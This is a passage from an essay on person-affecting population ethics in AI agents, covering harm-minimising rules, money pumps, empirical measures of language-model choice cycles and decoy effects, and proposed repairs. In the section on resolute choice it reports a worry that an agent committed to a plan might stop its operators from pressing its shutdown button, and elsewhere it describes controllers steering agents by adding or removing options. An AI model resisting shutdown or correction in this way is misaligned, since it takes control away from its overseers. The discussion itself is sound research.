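To see why, suppose each existing person is matched with themselves, the happiest new person in each option with the happiest new person in every other, the second happiest with the second happiest, and so on. No other matching gives less harm. Each matched group has one peak, which is the highest welfare any member has in any option. An option's harm is the sum of all the peaks minus the option's total welfare. For example, suppose the agent must create one of three pairs of people, with welfare levels of 5 and 10, 6 and 9, or 4 and 12. The peaks are 12 and 6, which sum to 18. The pairs' totals are 15, 15 and 16,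 so the harms are 3, 3 and 2. The agent therefore ranks the pairs by total welfare, as a total utilitarian would.

The problem arises when options differ in *how many* people they contain. A harm-minimiser might be unstable when deciding whether to found a new settlement, adopt a policy on family size or create conscious machines, but shouldn't be when deciding whether to build a railway that changes who is born but not how many people are born.

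*Repugnance and replacement* includes a case about conscious machines in which a new ability has drastic consequences. There are 8 billion humans alive, and the agent can choose between three futures:

| World | Humans alive now | Future humans | Artificial minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 billion at 1,000 | 1 trillion at 1,000 | none |
| A+ | 8 billion at 2,000 | 1 trillion at 2,000 | 10 trillion at 1 |
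| B | 8 billion, killed early, at 10 | none | 11 trillion at 10,000 |

If only A and A+ are possible, a harm-minimiser must choose A+, which does no harm. If the agent becomes able to create artificial minds with lives at 10,000, it must choose B, which does about 16 trillion units of harm, all to existing humans. A would now do about 9,000 trillion, mostly because a trillion future humans fall 9,000 short of the artificial minds matched with them, and A+ would do about 108,000 trillion.

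A total utilitarian would also choose B, and the agent is responding to an option it actually takes, so this isn't a case where an option the agent rejects changes its choice among the others. Still, an agent that had to double existing people's welfare would have to kill them after an upgrade, which is alarming. Meacham acknowledges that his view, like utilitarianism, leaves out our intuitions about rights, and he suggests either explaining them away or building them into the theory, in which case a right not to be killed would rule out B.

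### When the agent may only create no one

Adding options can also lead a harm-minimiser to create no one, even if everyone it could create would have a good life. Suppose that existing people are equally well off whatever the agent does. Creating no one then does no harm, so the agent may create people only if that does no harm either. If all the other options would create the same number of people, one of them is harmless only if its happiest person is at least as well off as the happiest person in each of the others, its second happiest at least as well off as their second happiest, and so on. If no option meets this condition, the agent must create no one.

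An agent that is still searching for plans may therefore change its mind repeatedly. Suppose it can create no one or a pair of people, and finds the possible pairs one at a time:

| Pair just found | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | Create no one or this pair |
| 6 and 9 | Create no one |
| 6 and 10 | Create no one or this pair |
| 7 and 9 | Create no one |
| 7 and 10 | Create no one or this pair |

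A new option can raise people's peaks but never lower them, so it can't make an earlier pair less harmful. The agent becomes free again to create someone only when it finds a new pair that is best at both ranks. Whether two people come to exist may depend on when the search ends.

*Repugnance and replacement* calls the view "implausibly antinatalist" for this kind of reason, and credits the point to Michelle Hutchinson. Roberts (2025) says in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* that antinatalism makes human extinction obligatory even if future people would be happy and would make nobody else worse off. If the only two options are extinction and survival under those conditions, a harm-minimiser may choose either. But if humanity could survive in two ways, neither best at every rank, and existing people had nothing at stake, the harm-minimiser would have to choose extinction.

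Thornley suggests that prospective parents of twins face something similar. Suppose they can have no children, give Amy 99 and Bobby 100, or give Amy 100 and Bobby 99. A view that counts every shortfall against an option but never counts a good life in its favour gives them a reason against each way of having the twins and none against having no children. He adds that even dividing time and money equally would harm each twin in the technical sense, because each could have had more.

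Saturating matching blocks the argument when the only ways to have the twins are these equal and opposite splits. Neither child exists yet, so we can match Amy at 99 with Bobby at 99, and Bobby at 100 with Amy at 100. Nobody falls short, and all three options are permissible. On a view that matched Amy with Amy, each split would involve 1 unit of harm.

But the problem returns if the parents can also give each twin 99.5. The worse-off twin in each unequal split is then half a unit short of 99.5, and one twin in the equal split is half a unit short of 100. Every way of having the twins does half a unit of harm, so the parents must have no children. Since parents can usually divide their attention in more than two ways, matching children by their welfare doesn't remove Thornley's worry.

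This result depends on existing people having nothing at stake, which is rarely true of parents. If having either pair in Asymmetric Creation would benefit a parent by 2 units, creating no one does 2 units of harm and creating either pair does only 1, so the agent must create one of the pairs. But a project that creates a million such pairs does a million units of harm, and the benefits to a small founding population may not outweigh that.

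An agent with very broad abilities might have a permissible option besides creating no one. Creating a single person with the best life that anyone could have is always harmless if existing people are unaffected. Where another option contains more people, we can match her with the least happy of them. If the agent in Asymmetric Creation could also create one person at 10, it would be permitted to do that or to create no one. Greater abilities may therefore push the agent towards creating a few excellent lives and away from creating many good ones.

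An agent can rarely bring about an outcome in which no one is created, since people will be born whatever the agent does. Meacham makes a related point in response to the objection that his view forbids having children because some of their descendants might have bad lives. He says that deciding not to have children also has effects that spread, and that we have no reason to think those effects will involve less harm.

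In *The paralysis argument*, William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen argue that, given plausible assumptions about the long-run effects of everyday actions, standard constraints on *doing* harm imply that we should do as little as possible. A harm-minimiser, by contrast, has no general reason to be passive, because it counts people's shortfalls whether or not it acts.

### Justified responses and erratic reversals

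Some changes of verdict are clearly justified. In a case that Thornley takes from Horton, creating Amy at 1 becomes wrong once the agent could create her at 100, just as creating the child at +5 became wrong once she could have had +10. An agent that ignored the new option would miss something that matters to Amy.

One reply in online discussion of the Morgenbesser comparison goes further. It argues that a new option gives the agent new information about what it can do, and any sensible agent may change its mind in response. On this account, Morgenbesser seems odd because he has given no reason for switching, whereas a person-affecting view supplies one. The reply is right that a change of verdict isn't suspicious in itself, but new information should have some bearing on the verdict it changes. In Asymmetric Creation, the new option is the pair at 6 and 9, which is no better than the pair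 at 5 and 10 even by the agent's own pairwise standards.

Thomas offers a principle that helps to separate these cases. He calls an option undominated if it would be permissible in a straight choice against each of the others, and he finds it compelling that undominated options should be among the permissible ones. An option should therefore become wrong only if some available alternative beats it. We can apply this to the changes of verdict considered so far:

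| Option that becomes wrong | Option added | Does the added option beat it? | May the agent choose the added option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy at 1 | Amy at 100 | Yes | Yes |
| The pair at 5 and 10 | The pair at 10 and 20 | Yes | Yes |
| *y* | *z* | Yes | No |
| The pair at 5 and 10 | The pair at 6 and 9 | No | No |
| Anne at 10 and Bob at 10 | Anne at −2,000 and Bob at 1,000 | No | No |

In the first two rows, the agent has learned that it can create someone with a better life, and it may do so. These changes are compatible with stable agency. One can still object if the agent responds by creating no one, but the view does not require that response.

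The last two rows are erratic because the added option changes what the agent does, even though it neither beats the old one nor is itself permissible. A defender can avoid both reversals by using Thomas's method, without giving up any pairwise verdict.

The change from *y* to *x* is harder to classify. The agent has a reason to give up *y*, because P could have had 11. But it ends up with *x*, in which P never exists and Q is worse off than in *y*. If the agent chose *y* or *z* instead, a controller could still change its choice by removing an option. To prevent this, a defender would have to reject one of three verdicts: that the agent should raise Q from 5 to 8 when this also creates a good life, that it should prefer the higher total when the same two people exist either way, or that it should not reduce Q from 5 to 0 to create P.

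## What has been measured in AI systems

The agents described so far follow their moral rule without mistakes. Most current AI agents run on language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to answer prompts, and their choices can vary with wording, order and chance. Researchers have measured how often these choices form cycles and how far an extra option shifts them. None of the studies described here trained or instructed a model to follow a person-affecting rule. Their results are useful background on how consistently models choose in general, but we can't infer from them how a model would behave if it held a wide view.

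### Cycles in pairwise choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from 500 short descriptions of the world, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They usually gave each prompt ten times, and swapped the order of the options. They then sampled groups of three outcomes and calculated the probability of a cycle, in which the model prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. More capable models produced fewer cycles, and the probability fell below 1% for the largest models.

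The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which newer generations have replaced, so the exact figure is out of date. Cycles could also be frequent on one subject, such as whom to create, even though the average across all kinds of outcomes is low.

Even on the right subject, the rate of cycles would be hard to interpret. Suppose an agent with a wide view picks at random whenever both options are permissible. It chooses Amy over no one half the time, no one over Bobby half the time, and Bobby over Amy every time, so one sample in four contains a cycle. An agent that is indifferent among the three and always chooses at random would produce cycles at the same rate.

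Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used a more revealing test. They asked seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. They used four wordings of the question, presented the options in both orders, and labelled them with random letters.

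Suppose a model picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time. If its choices reflect a single ranking plus random noise, its rate of picking X over Z should be at least as high as the larger of those two rates. Every model fell short of this by more than noise could explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. On the car dilemmas, the average shortfall typically exceeded the level expected from noise by 8.6 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B and 3.3 points for Gemma 4 31B. On city populations, it exceeded that level by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B.

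A model can fail this test without choosing in a cycle. For example, a model that picks X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 90% of the time and X over Z only 60% of the time fails, although its majority choices form a consistent ranking. But some failures were cycles. An older model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

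Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each consistent on its own. Using several rankings often predicted choices on unseen pairs better than using one. Switching can't be the whole explanation, however, because a single ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices on the car dilemmas, and the model still failed the test there.

The simplest wide view also has this structure, since Stewart's two rankings, one with creating Bobby at the top and the other with creating no one at the top, can represent it. An agent that followed one of these rankings at random would always choose Bobby over Amy, but would choose either of them over no one only half the time. To pass the test, it would have to choose Bobby over no one every time. The test could therefore detect a wide view if the items were about creating people. The people in the car dilemmas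 already exist, so the failures there are not evidence of a wide view.

Cycle rates also depend on what a model is comparing. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) presents a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions. It reports cycles in 4.7% of tests when GPT-4o judged the answers, 12.2% with Llama-4 and 15.3% with Gemini-2.5, all of which are older models.

### What an added option does

Detecting option-set dependence requires comparing an agent's choices with and without a third option, so tests on pairs can't do it. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, made this comparison with jev-1.13.0, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model. The model was given 2,500 texts from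 three standard datasets and had to identify what a customer wanted or what a news story was about.

For each text, the researchers measured the odds between the right answer and the strongest wrong one, then added a third option. They focused on 647 texts where the model gave both answers at least a 5% chance. On the two datasets of customer requests, even adding an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability typically changed the odds by a factor of about 1.2, after correction for random variation between calls. Adding a reworded copy of the wrong answer changed them by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. Over all the texts in the banking dataset, the model's top choice changed in 5–6% of cases for most kinds of added option, and in 15% for the reworded answer.

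This is a small example of unchosen options influencing a choice. There is no moral reason for them to do so, since a customer's request means the same thing however many labels are on the list.

Rajput and colleagues almost eliminated the effect by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option, but the model then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. Judging each option separately would also prevent an agent from following a wide view at all, because separate scores produce a single ranking, and no single ranking fits the view's verdicts on creating no one, creating Amy and creating Bobby. An agent with a wide view has to look at the other options, so engineers can't make it stable simply by hiding them.

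Marketing researchers study a more specific effect, which involves decoys. A decoy is clearly worse than one product but not clearly worse than another, and adding it tends to make people choose the product that beats it. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bösch as showing that decoys shift the product choices of agents that operate graphical interfaces. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) credits Itzhak and colleagues with finding the effect in language models trained to follow instructions. These second-hand accounts are weaker evidence than the experiment on jev-1.13.0. In that experiment, an option resembling the wrong answer took probability away from it, which is the opposite of a decoy effect. The results needn't conflict, since a label similar to the wrong answer isn't necessarily worse than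 it.

### Order, labels and sales cues

Shopping agents also respond to changes that leave the option set unchanged. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, using a mock online shop they built that showed eight products in two rows of four. They ran 500 scenarios in each of eight product categories and randomised the products' positions, prices, ratings and tags.

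They estimate that moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of being chosen over a given rival by about 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference. The agents also made plain mistakes. When products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15% of the time.

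These models date from 2025, but newer ones have similar biases. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026) asked models including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash to choose products from pictures of shelves. It varied the products, positions and letter labels independently to separate preference for a product from preference for its label. The label "A" multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by up to 8.8. When grey paint hid the products in real photographs, Qwen3.8-Flash still picked the first letter 45.3% of the time, compared with the 9.0% expected if it had chosen evenly.

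The models nevertheless kept much the same product preferences across camera angles and wordings. Kim and colleagues estimated the label and position effects once for each type of image and subtracted them, which reduced the 45.3% to 13.9%. A bias that we can subtract this way is separate from the model's preferences.

Some shifts are harder to call mistakes. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to pick a premium product after a cue about pleasure as after a cue about practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the rate by 248%, which seems reasonable because someone buying a treat probably wants something nicer. Paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account raised it by 36%, which is harder to justify.

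*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes another experiment, ABxLab, in which prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive texts produced large, predictable shifts in several agents' choices. A good shopper should respond to price and rating, so we can't tell from the size of a shift whether it is a flaw. We have to know what goal the agent is supposed to serve.

A model that buys a different product because of a decoy is applying its aims badly, and better training might stop it, but a harm-minimiser following a wide view is applying its rule correctly when it stops creating Amy because Bobby becomes possible. A more capable model could make the first kind of shift less often and the second more reliably. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles in larger models, but this is therefore little reassurance about a model told to follow a wide view.

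### What nobody seems to have tested

Brief searches found no experiment that offers a language model the trades of a money pump, and none in which models answer population-ethics cases.

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, came close to the first. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both long superseded, to choose between cards from the strategy game Dominion, using 50 random sets of six cards. GPT-4's choices contained fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo's. When the researchers showed GPT-4 a cycle and asked whether to keep or remove it, the model always chose to remove it. They never offered it trades, so we don't know whether it would have paid to trade around a cycle. The model also had no principled reason to keep its cycles, as a committed harm-minimiser might.

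### An experiment that would test a wide view

Researchers could give a current model three sets of instructions. The first would tell it to minimise harm as Meacham defines it, including his rules for matching people. The second would tell it to maximise total welfare, and the third would give it no moral rule. They should first check that the model can calculate harm correctly in simple cases, because arithmetic mistakes could otherwise look like instability.

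The first part would use single choices. For each case, the model would see every pair of options and then the full set, with names, labels and order randomised. It would list all the permissible options before picking one, because a forced choice alone can't distinguish "I may do either" from a weak preference. Mazeika and colleagues found that models often deal with indifference by always picking the same letter.

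Some cases should make the harm-minimiser change its verdict. With Anne and Bob, it should switch from option 2 to option 1 when the terrible option 3 is added, while the model maximising total welfare should stay with option 2. Other cases should not change the harm-minimiser's ranking, such as a choice among pairs of people at 5 and 10, 6 and 9, and 4 and 12. If its verdicts change much more often in the first group than in the second, the rule is probably responsible. If they change equally often in both, the cause is more likely the kind of noise and bias that Rajput and colleagues measured. Repeating each question would show how much of the change is random.

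The second part would use the settlement plans W1, W2 and W3, with Ruth's welfare starting at 100. The theory gives exact predictions:

| Offers | Minimising harm | Maximising total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| The three trades, each revealed only when it comes | W1, Ruth at 63 | W3, Ruth at 72 |
| The same trades, all announced at the start | W1, Ruth at 100, if it compares all reachable outcomes; W2, Ruth at 101, if it works backwards in pairs | W3, Ruth at 72 |
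| The Upfront Money Pump | W1, Ruth at 63 | W3, Ruth at 72 |

Ruth also loses under total welfare, but the future residents gain more than she loses. A harm-minimising model might still refuse to let her end at 63 with the plan unchanged. Researchers would then need to find out whether it had miscalculated, kept to an earlier plan or disregarded the instruction because the result looked absurd. Its written reasoning might help but wouldn't be conclusive.

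A third part would train the view into a model instead of stating it in a prompt. As a precedent, Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on unseen questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

The usual method of training on human preferences would not work unmodified, because it gives each answer a single score and, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains, single scores can't represent a cycle. The paper discusses a model that can represent cyclic preferences by giving each answer a list of numbers. The model still compares answers two at a time, so it doesn't specify which of three answers to choose.

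Researchers could use this gap by training a model only on a wide view's pairwise verdicts and then giving it sets of three options. The case of Anne and Bob would be especially informative, because Meacham's rule and Thomas's method agree about every pair but not about the full set. A model that chose option 1 from all three would have arrived at something like Meacham's rule and could be steered in the same way. Choosing option 2 would suggest something like Thomas's method.

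## What would make such an agent stable, and at what cost

Any repair should deal with two cases. In one, a harm-minimiser gives up 37 units of Ruth's welfare for a settlement plan it already had. In the other, it chooses *x* if *z* is possible and *y* if *z* is not.

Ruth has 100 under the original plan, W1 (ten people at 10). She has 101 under W2 (ten at 10 and ten at 5), 72 under W3 (twenty at 9), and 63 after paying to return to W1. Q has 5 under *x*, 8 under *y* and 0 under *z*. P doesn't exist under *x*, and has 1 under *y* and 11 under *z*.

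### Measuring harm against a fixed list

Suppose the agent always works out people's peaks from a fixed list of outcomes written by its designers, whether or not those outcomes are still available. Each listed outcome then does a fixed amount of harm, so the agent has a single ranking and satisfies alpha and beta. With all four settlement outcomes on the list, W1 with Ruth at 100 does 1 unit of harm and the others do between 38 and 40. The agent refuses every offer, whatever their order. With *x*, *y* and *z* on the list, the agent chooses *x* over *y* even after Q has destroyed the water source, so she gains nothing by destroying it.

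The drawback is that the source might also dry up naturally. Nobody could then give P more than 1, yet the agent would still leave Q at 5, because a life at 1 is worse for P than one that is no longer possible. A longer list makes this worse. If the list includes an outcome with one person at 1,000, creating Bobby at 100 does 900 units of harm, and the agent must create no one even if 100 is the best life anyone could really have.

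A shorter list leaves out options that turn up later. If only *x* and *y* are on the list when *z* becomes possible, the agent has to decide what to do about the 10 units by which P would exceed her listed peak:

| Treatment of *z* | Harm of *x* | Harm of *y* | Harm of *z* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the 10 units | 3 | 0 | 8 | *y* |
| Subtract them from the harm | 3 | 0 | −2 | *z* |
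| Add *z* to the list | 3 | 10 | 8 | *x* |

Ignoring such gains gives up the wide verdict. If the list contains only creating no one and creating Amy, the agent may still create Amy after Bobby becomes possible. Subtracting them gives up neutrality, because creating Bobby would then score −99 and the agent would have to create him. Adding each new option to the list brings back option-set dependence.

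A reasonable compromise is to let the list grow but never shrink. The agent would then still count W3 after that offer had expired, which would defeat the Upfront Money Pump. Surprise offers could still bring Ruth down to 63, but only once. If the exploiter began a second round by offering W2 with Ruth at 64, accepting would do 77 units of harm and refusing would do 38, so the agent would refuse.

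Whoever writes the first list still has a lot of power, because whether Q gets 5 or 8 depends on whether the list includes *z*. But operators can publish a list for others to check, which is harder to do when the options keep changing.

### Choosing a plan and keeping to it

A resolute agent that knows about every offer can plan to refuse them all, so Ruth keeps her 100. Petersen (2023) notes in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that AI alignment researchers often discuss an informal version of resolute choice under the name "updatelessness".

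This repair requires a lot of foresight. If the agent knows only about the first offer, its best plan is to accept W2, and that plan doesn't cover W3. The agent could adopt a policy for offers it can't foresee, but it would need a way to compare outcomes across different option sets, which it lacked in the first place.

The agent also needs a reliable memory. Its plan must survive restarts, software updates and handovers between copies. Anyone who can edit the stored plan can steer the agent without changing its options.

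An agent that stays committed to a plan against its current verdict may also keep to the plan when its operators have good reason to change it. A commenter on Petersen's post raises a similar worry that an agent that has settled on a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button might stop its operators from pressing it. Designers would have to teach the agent to tell a legitimate correction from an exploiter's offer.

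Resoluteness doesn't help with *x*, *y* and *z*, because the agent's verdict already depends on the option set when it makes its plan. If it knows about *z*, it plans *x*. If *z* then disappears, keeping to the plan leaves Q at 5 even though the reason for choosing *x* is gone. A plan to switch to *y* if *z* disappears would help Q, but would also give her a reason to destroy the water source.

### Refusing anything worse than an option already passed up

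In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option if it strictly prefers one it has already turned down. This rule restricts the agent without requiring it to follow a plan.

Thornley designed the rule for agents with *preferential gaps*, his term for pairs of options that an agent still can't rank when one is made slightly better or worse. Such an agent might swap a Fabergé egg and a dollar for its wedding album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. The rule forbids the second swap because the agent has already turned down the egg with the dollar.

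Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. If both were worse than A, it would have foreseen this and kept A, so at least one of them is not worse. If B is worse than A, the rule requires the agent to take C. That would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and we have already ruled out both being worse.

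The proof doesn't cover the harm-minimiser, whose pairwise verdicts form a cycle. When the three settlement trades come one at a time, the agent accepts W2 and so passes up W1 with Ruth at 100. It must then refuse W3 with Ruth at 72, because W1 with Ruth at 100 beats it. Refusing stops the payments but leaves the agent at W2, where ten people will live at 5 when they could have lived at 9, even though the agent's own pairwise verdict was that it should switch to W3.

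The rule does better against the Upfront Money Pump. By the third offer, the agent has turned down W3 with Ruth at 72, which beats W2 with Ruth at 101, so it must refuse W2. Knowing this, it can safely refuse the first two offers, and Ruth keeps her 100. The rule also protects Q from a controller who offers *y* in place of *x* and then reveals *z*. Since *x* beats *z*, the agent stays at *y* and Q keeps her 8.

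However, a strict cycle can leave the agent with no permissible option. Suppose it picks *x* from all three options and Q then destroys the water source. The agent may not switch to *y*, because it turned down *z*, which beats *y*, and it may not keep *x*, because it turned down *y*, which beats *x*. The agent stranded at W2 has the same problem if the exploiter next offers W1 with Ruth at 63. It may not accept, because it turned down W1 with Ruth at 100, and it may not stay, because it turned down W3.

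Even without cycles, the rule makes a wide view restrictive. An agent that once declined to create Bobby is never permitted to create Amy, and it must keep a record of every option it has turned down.

### Replacing the cycle with gaps

Petersen develops a related rule for agents that choose between whole plans. The agent first finds the plans that are acceptable now, then picks any of these that none of the others beat at an earlier point. He proves that such an agent avoids both sure losses and missed sure gains if its preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that they contain no cycle with at least one strict preference. Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) shows that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the simpler rule on which Petersen builds to select something.

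The harm-minimiser fails the condition, but we can change its verdicts so that it passes. When W1 and W2 are the only options and nobody else is affected, both are permissible. If we treat this as a preferential gap instead of a tie, then W1 beats W3, W3 beats W2, and neither W1 nor W2 beats the other, so there is no cycle.

The gap has to be wide enough to remain when Ruth's welfare changes. W1 beats W3 if Ruth loses less than 10 units of welfare when the agent chooses W1, and W3 beats W2 if she loses less than 30 when it chooses W3. To rule out every cycle, the agent must therefore never be required to choose W2 over W1 when Ruth would gain less than 40. It is permitted to deny her a gain of 39 because that gain comes with ten extra happy people. Similarly, there must be a gap between *x* and *y* for any gain to Q of less than 10. If *z* disappears, the agent is then permitted but not required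 to help Q, so destroying the water source no longer guarantees her anything.

These preferences are still not transitive, since W1 beats W3 and W3 beats W2, but W1 does not beat W2. Petersen's main results don't need transitivity, but he assumes it when he considers options the agent did not foresee.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts from proofs in population ethics that several attractive principles together imply a cycle. He suggests that an AI system should treat such a cycle as evidence that some of the comparisons are uncertain. He also proves that if "at least as good as" is transitive, at least two comparisons in the cycle must be uncertain, because if we were sure of all but one, those would settle the last. Transitivity would therefore require a gap between W3 and either W1 or W2, in addition to the one between W1 and W2.

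On critical range utilitarianism with an infinite range, which Thomas mentions, the second gap is between W1 and W3. Put simply, one outcome beats another if it has greater total welfare and no more people. So creating Bobby beats creating Amy, creating no one beats creating someone miserable, and neither creating Bobby nor creating no one beats the other. An agent that may choose any unbeaten option has a wide view, and its choices are path independent because "beats" is transitive on this theory.

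Adding Thornley's rule also stops the agent from ending up with a worse version of a plan it passed up. In the settlement case, it may accept W2 and must then accept W3 with Ruth at 72. It must refuse to return to W1 with Ruth at 63, because it passed up the same plan with Ruth at 100. Ruth has lost 28, but the settlement now has twenty people at 9 instead of ten at 10. The agent should also keep its current plan unless something beats it. Otherwise it could switch back and forth between W1 and W3 for no reason, even if nobody lost anything.

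The drawback is weaker protection for people who already exist. In the other case, *z* beats *y*, and *x* is incomparable with both. The agent may therefore reduce Q from 5 to 0 to create P at 11, which the harm-minimiser would refuse to do in a choice between only *x* and *z*. It may also choose a vast population of lives barely worth living over a small population of excellent ones. Many people who like person-affecting views would find this hard to accept. Still, an agent that follows the theory can accept the wide verdict about Amy and Bobby without being unstable.

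### Whether capable agents must lose their gaps

This solution would not last if agents inevitably filled in their preferential gaps as they became more capable. Some AI safety researchers have argued for a conclusion of this kind using the *coherence argument*. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives every outcome a number and chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average. According to the argument, theorems show that any agent we can't describe in this way is liable to choose a strategy that is worse for it than another available one. On this view, sufficiently advanced agents won't do that, so they will behave like expected-utility maximisers.

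Thornley replies that no such theorems exist. The best-known candidate, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness, which rules out preferential gaps. It doesn't cover what happens to agents that violate the axioms. Another candidate, the complete class theorem, does concern bad strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

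A critic in the comments offers a theorem. Suppose an agent has a fixed price for moving from any world to any other, and nobody can money-pump it. If it would pay to move from a first world to a second and from the second to a third, then it would not pay to move from the third back to the first. Thornley accepts this but points out that it rules out only cycles, and an agent without cycles can still have gaps in its preferences.

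Both sides therefore agree that cyclic preferences leave an agent open to exploitation. The critic's theorem doesn't strictly apply to Meacham's view, because what a harm-minimiser would pay for a trade can depend on options other than the two worlds being traded. But the Upfront Money Pump works even on a harm-minimiser that takes into account every world it could still reach.

Writers disagree more about gaps in preferences. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why not subagents* that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete those preferences. Thornley objects that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one way for such systems to make decisions, and that it is short-sighted.

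In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson designs a pump specifically for agents with gaps. The agent knows that if it refuses the first offer, its later choices could permissibly lead to a larger loss, so it immediately pays a small amount to avoid that risk. The argument assumes that options no longer available should not affect what an agent chooses now. Thornley's rule violates this assumption because the agent has to remember what it turned down. Gustafsson considers the rule irrational because a lost option is a sunk cost.

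But Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while the coherence argument is a prediction about what capable agents will be like. If remembering its past options protects an agent from loss, it is hard to see what would lead it to give up the gaps in its preferences. Seamus Bradley also argues in *Pick the sugar* that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time.

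A subtler worry is that following such a rule might gradually make an agent act as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls *trammelling*. He argues that this doesn't happen if no new outcomes become available. If new ones do, he proves under certain assumptions that at least as many choices always remain open as there are groups of outcomes that the agent can compare with one another. The commenter who raised the shutdown worry replies that the agent completes its preferences at the start, when it chooses a plan, and behaves predictably from then on.

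The objection matters for shutdown, which depends on how the agent actually behaves. Thornley, who posts as EJT, hopes incomplete preferences could help keep agents willing to shut down. The objection matters less for neutrality, which concerns what an agent is permitted to do. If an agent could permissibly have created Bobby or no one, it does not violate neutrality by predictably carrying out whichever plan it picked.

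### Giving up neutrality

A total utilitarian agent needs none of these devices. In the settlement case, it moves from W1 to W2 to W3 and stops. In the other case, the totals of *x*, *y* and *z* are 5, 9 and 11, so it chooses *z* if it can and *y* otherwise. Removing an option it wouldn't have chosen doesn't change its choice, and it doesn't need to remember its past options or choices.

In return, the agent must create Bobby and reduce Q to 0 for the sake of someone who need never have existed. Thomas gives an extreme example of such a trade-off, in which humanity could have a future containing 10²⁰ flourishing lives. Replacing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction with a one-in-a-billion chance of that future adds 100 billion flourishing lives in expectation. On the total view, this gain would justify destroying all the well-being of the eight billion people alive today, ten times over.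 Rights might forbid this, but the agent would need a source for them other than its ranking.

Other complete rankings have different drawbacks. Eckersley cites a theorem by Arrhenius, according to which every such ranking has at least one of six unwelcome implications. These include the repugnant conclusion and the implication that adding a few horribly tortured people can be better than adding many people with good lives. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of the six into an AI system while people disagree so much about which to accept.

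Letting the system learn its ranking from people doesn't remove the difficulty, because supervisors who compare outcomes in pairs will give answers that conflict in the same way. Eckersley also mentions a concern that some methods of learning from people may be biased towards person-affecting views, because they pool the preferences of people who already exist. Designers could therefore end up with an agent that has some of these problems without choosing a wide view.

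### Using the view only to forbid

A more modest repair uses the view only to rule out actions that do more harm than some alternative. The agent gets its goals from elsewhere, such as its operators' instructions, and is always allowed to leave things as they are. Nobody can then force it to pay for nothing. It can refuse every offer in the Upfront Money Pump, and if it has accepted W2 for Ruth's sake, it can stay there.

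A controller can still stop the agent from acting by making *z* possible, because the view then rules out *y* and Q stays at 5. In Ross's case of Anne and Bob, adding the terrible third option would likewise rule out the option that gives both good lives. The agent is safer because a controller can't push it into a harmful act, but an agent that allocates medical care can also do great damage by not acting.

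In *Deontology and Safe Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher William D'Alessandro argues more generally that an AI system can follow moral rules without being safe, and vice versa, and that systems governed by standard deontological rules need not be especially safe.

A harm-minimising veto can be dangerous in this way. If humanity could survive in two ways, neither of which was best at every rank, and existing people had nothing at stake, the view would veto both. An agent that does nothing by default would then let humanity die out.

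Eckersley lists several fallbacks for an agent facing an uncertain choice, and considers none of them ideal. The agent could do nothing, choose at random, treat the uncertain options as equally good, search for a clearly better option, do research to break the tie, or ask a human. Searching is especially awkward for a harm-minimiser, since each new option can change its verdict on the old ones. Asking a human seems best in the extinction case, where the agent has time and the mistake would be irreversible. However, the human should see all the options together, because a series of pairwise questions could produce the same cycle in their answers.
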